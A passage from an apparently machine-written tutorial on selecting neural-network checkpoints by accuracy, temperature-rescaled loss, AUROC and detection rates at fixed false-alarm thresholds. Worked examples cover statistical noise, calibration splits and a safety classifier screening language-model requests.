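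From epoch 30 to 40, accuracy falls by a point while the rescaled loss improves by 0.017. The network makes more mistakes but has become better at giving its doubtful answers low confidence, as checkpoint C did in the earlier examples. Epoch 40 is the better checkpoint to keep if the probabilities will be used, and epoch 30 is better if only the top class is needed. Checking accuracy class by class is also useful, because if most of the new mistakes are wrong predictions of the same class, adding an intercept for each class may recover the lost accuracy.

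From epoch 40 to 50, the raw loss rises by 0.078 and accuracy falls again. Growing overconfidence accounts for 0.043 of the rise. The other 0.035 is a rise in the rescaled loss, which no temperature can undo, so the developer should go back to the checkpoint from epoch 40. If the rescaled loss starts rising early in every run, the developer should change the training, for example by using more data, stronger regularization or weight averaging.

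Rescaled loss can rise even when the network separates the classes as well as before, because its calibration errors have become harder for one temperature to correct. For example, it may now overstate the probabilities of some classes and understate those of others. To check, the developer can fit vector scaling for each checkpoint on part of the validation set and measure the loss on the rest. If that loss hasn't risen between the two checkpoints, the problem is mainly calibration.

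### How much of a difference is noise?

With 5,000 validation examples and 90% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000) = 0.0042, or 0.42 percentage points

If two checkpoints had been tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.60 points, so the one-point fall from epoch 30 to 40 would be weak evidence of a real change.

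Both checkpoints classify the same examples, however, so the difference in accuracy depends only on the examples that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong. If 130 went from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is about √210 / 5,000, or 0.29 points. The one-point fall is then about 3.4 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance.

The same method works for the rescaled loss. Suppose the losses at each checkpoint have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats. If the checkpoints had separate validation sets, the standard error of the difference would be 0.016, almost as large as the improvement of 0.017 from epoch 30 to 40. If the change on each example has a standard deviation of only 0.4, comparing the checkpoints example by example reduces the standard error to 0.006. The improvement of 0.002 from epoch 20 to 30 is well below both standard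 errors.

When the accuracy curve is flat, the chosen epoch varies from run to run. On the satellite images, Ranjan and colleagues found that the epoch with the best validation error had a standard deviation of 19 epochs across eight runs, while the lowest raw loss came at epoch 2 almost every time. The accuracy of the chosen checkpoints varied much less, so this instability needn't do much harm, but one run's best epoch is a poor guide to how long the next run should be. The curves for averaged weights were much smoother, which makes them more reliable for choosing an epoch automatically.

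Repeated use of a validation set also makes the best score too high. If 100 checkpoints had the same true accuracy and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, the best score would overstate that accuracy by about 1.1 points on average. The effect is smaller within a single run, because the checkpoints' errors are strongly correlated. It grows when a developer also compares dozens of settings on the same examples.

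Comparing examples accounts for the noise in one validation set, but not for differences between training runs. A new learning rate that lowers the rescaled loss in one run may raise it in the next. To compare training settings, rather than checkpoints of a single run, a developer should train with each setting from several random starts.

### When to use separate calibration data

For monitoring, it is fine to fit the temperature and calculate the rescaled loss on the same validation examples. Berta and colleagues compared this with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the examples is used to test a temperature fitted on the other four fifths. The two methods led to about equally good checkpoints.

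This is because fitting k parameters on n examples makes the loss on those examples lower than the loss on new ones, by about k/n nats on average under a standard statistical approximation. With 5,000 examples, the gap for temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, is 0.0002 nats, far too small to affect the choice of checkpoint. Vector scaling for 100 classes fits about 200 parameters, so the gap is about 0.04 nats, larger than the differences between most of the checkpoints in the invented log. Matrix scaling for 100 classes fits 10,100 parameters, more than there are examples, and the approximation no longer applies.

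So separate calibration data are worthwhile in these cases:

- **The method fits many numbers.** Vector scaling, matrix scaling and isotonic regression should have their own examples, or at least cross-validation.
- **The developer will report the calibration error.** The examples that fitted the temperature or chose the checkpoint will make the network look better calibrated than it is, so the reported figure should come from the test set.
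- **The network will face different data.** If the validation images come from an old camera and new images will come from another, the final temperature should come from labelled images taken with the new camera.

With only a few hundred labelled validation examples, splitting them between checkpoint selection and recalibration can do more harm than good. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of measured accuracy is 1.3 percentage points with 500 examples and 1.9 with 250. It is usually better to use all the examples for both purposes, restrict recalibration to a single temperature, and keep a separate test set if possible.

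### Choosing a measure for the intended use

The validation measure should score the network in the form in which people will use it.

| Use | Measure for choosing a checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Only the top class | Accuracy, with rescaled loss to decide near-ties |
| Probabilities after temperature scaling | Rescaled loss |
| Probabilities exactly as the network outputs them | Raw loss |
| Decisions with known costs | Average cost of the decisions |
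| Ranking cases by risk | A ranking measure, such as AUROC |
| Alarms with a limited false-alarm rate | Share of true cases caught at that rate |

The rescaled loss can still help when only the top class matters, because accuracy often can't distinguish neighbouring checkpoints. If two checkpoints differ by 5 correct answers out of 5,000, the checkpoint with the lower rescaled loss is probably the better choice.

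If the developer knows how much harm each kind of mistake does, they should calculate the average harm from acting on the rescaled probabilities. A checkpoint can have a slightly higher rescaled loss than another and still lead to less harmful decisions at the threshold that matters, such as 0.8 in the spam example. But the average harm is noisier than the loss because it depends only on the decisions, so the developer should check the advantage on a reasonable number of examples.

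AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two fraud detectors from an earlier section show why accuracy is a bad substitute. The early one gives every payment the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the later one has an AUROC of 0.89. Yet the early one has the higher accuracy, 90% compared with 88%. In the tabular experiments by Berta and colleagues, choosing by accuracy often led to a very poor AUROC, and choosing by rescaled loss frequently gave a better AUROC than choosing by raw loss.

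Temperature scaling doesn't affect AUROC in a two-class task, because it keeps the scores in the same order. With more classes, it can change how examples rank for a particular class, so the developer should calculate AUROC from the probabilities people will use.

### Safety classifiers and fixed alarm thresholds

Some classifiers raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold. For example, a safety classifier might screen requests to a language model and send suspicious ones to a reviewer. If it screens a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 unnecessary reviews a day. The important measure is then how many harmful requests it catches at that false-alarm rate, and metrics that average over all thresholds can hide this.

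Suppose two classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first gives half of the harmful requests higher scores than any harmless request, but can't distinguish the other half from harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it catches 50% of the harmful requests. The second gives harmful requests slightly higher scores on average, and the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. At the same false-alarm rate, it catches 1.6% of the harmful requests.

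The developer has to set the threshold again for each checkpoint. If the logits double between two checkpoints, a request that scored 0.81 will now score 0.95, even though the ranking is the same. A threshold fixed at 0.95 would raise more alarms at the later checkpoint, and a developer might mistake the extra detections for progress. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 does the reverse, lowering a raw score of 0.95 to 0.81, so a threshold chosen on raw scores has to change too.

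Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless examples. With 5,000 of them, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to only five false alarms. If the developer sets the threshold at the fifth-highest harmless score, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.03% and 0.2%. Estimating it to within about 10% of its value would take around 100 false alarms, and therefore 100,000 harmless examples. Harmful examples are usually much scarcer. With 200 of them, a detection rate of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a small difference between checkpoints is weak evidence that one is better unless the same checkpoint also does better on fresh examples.
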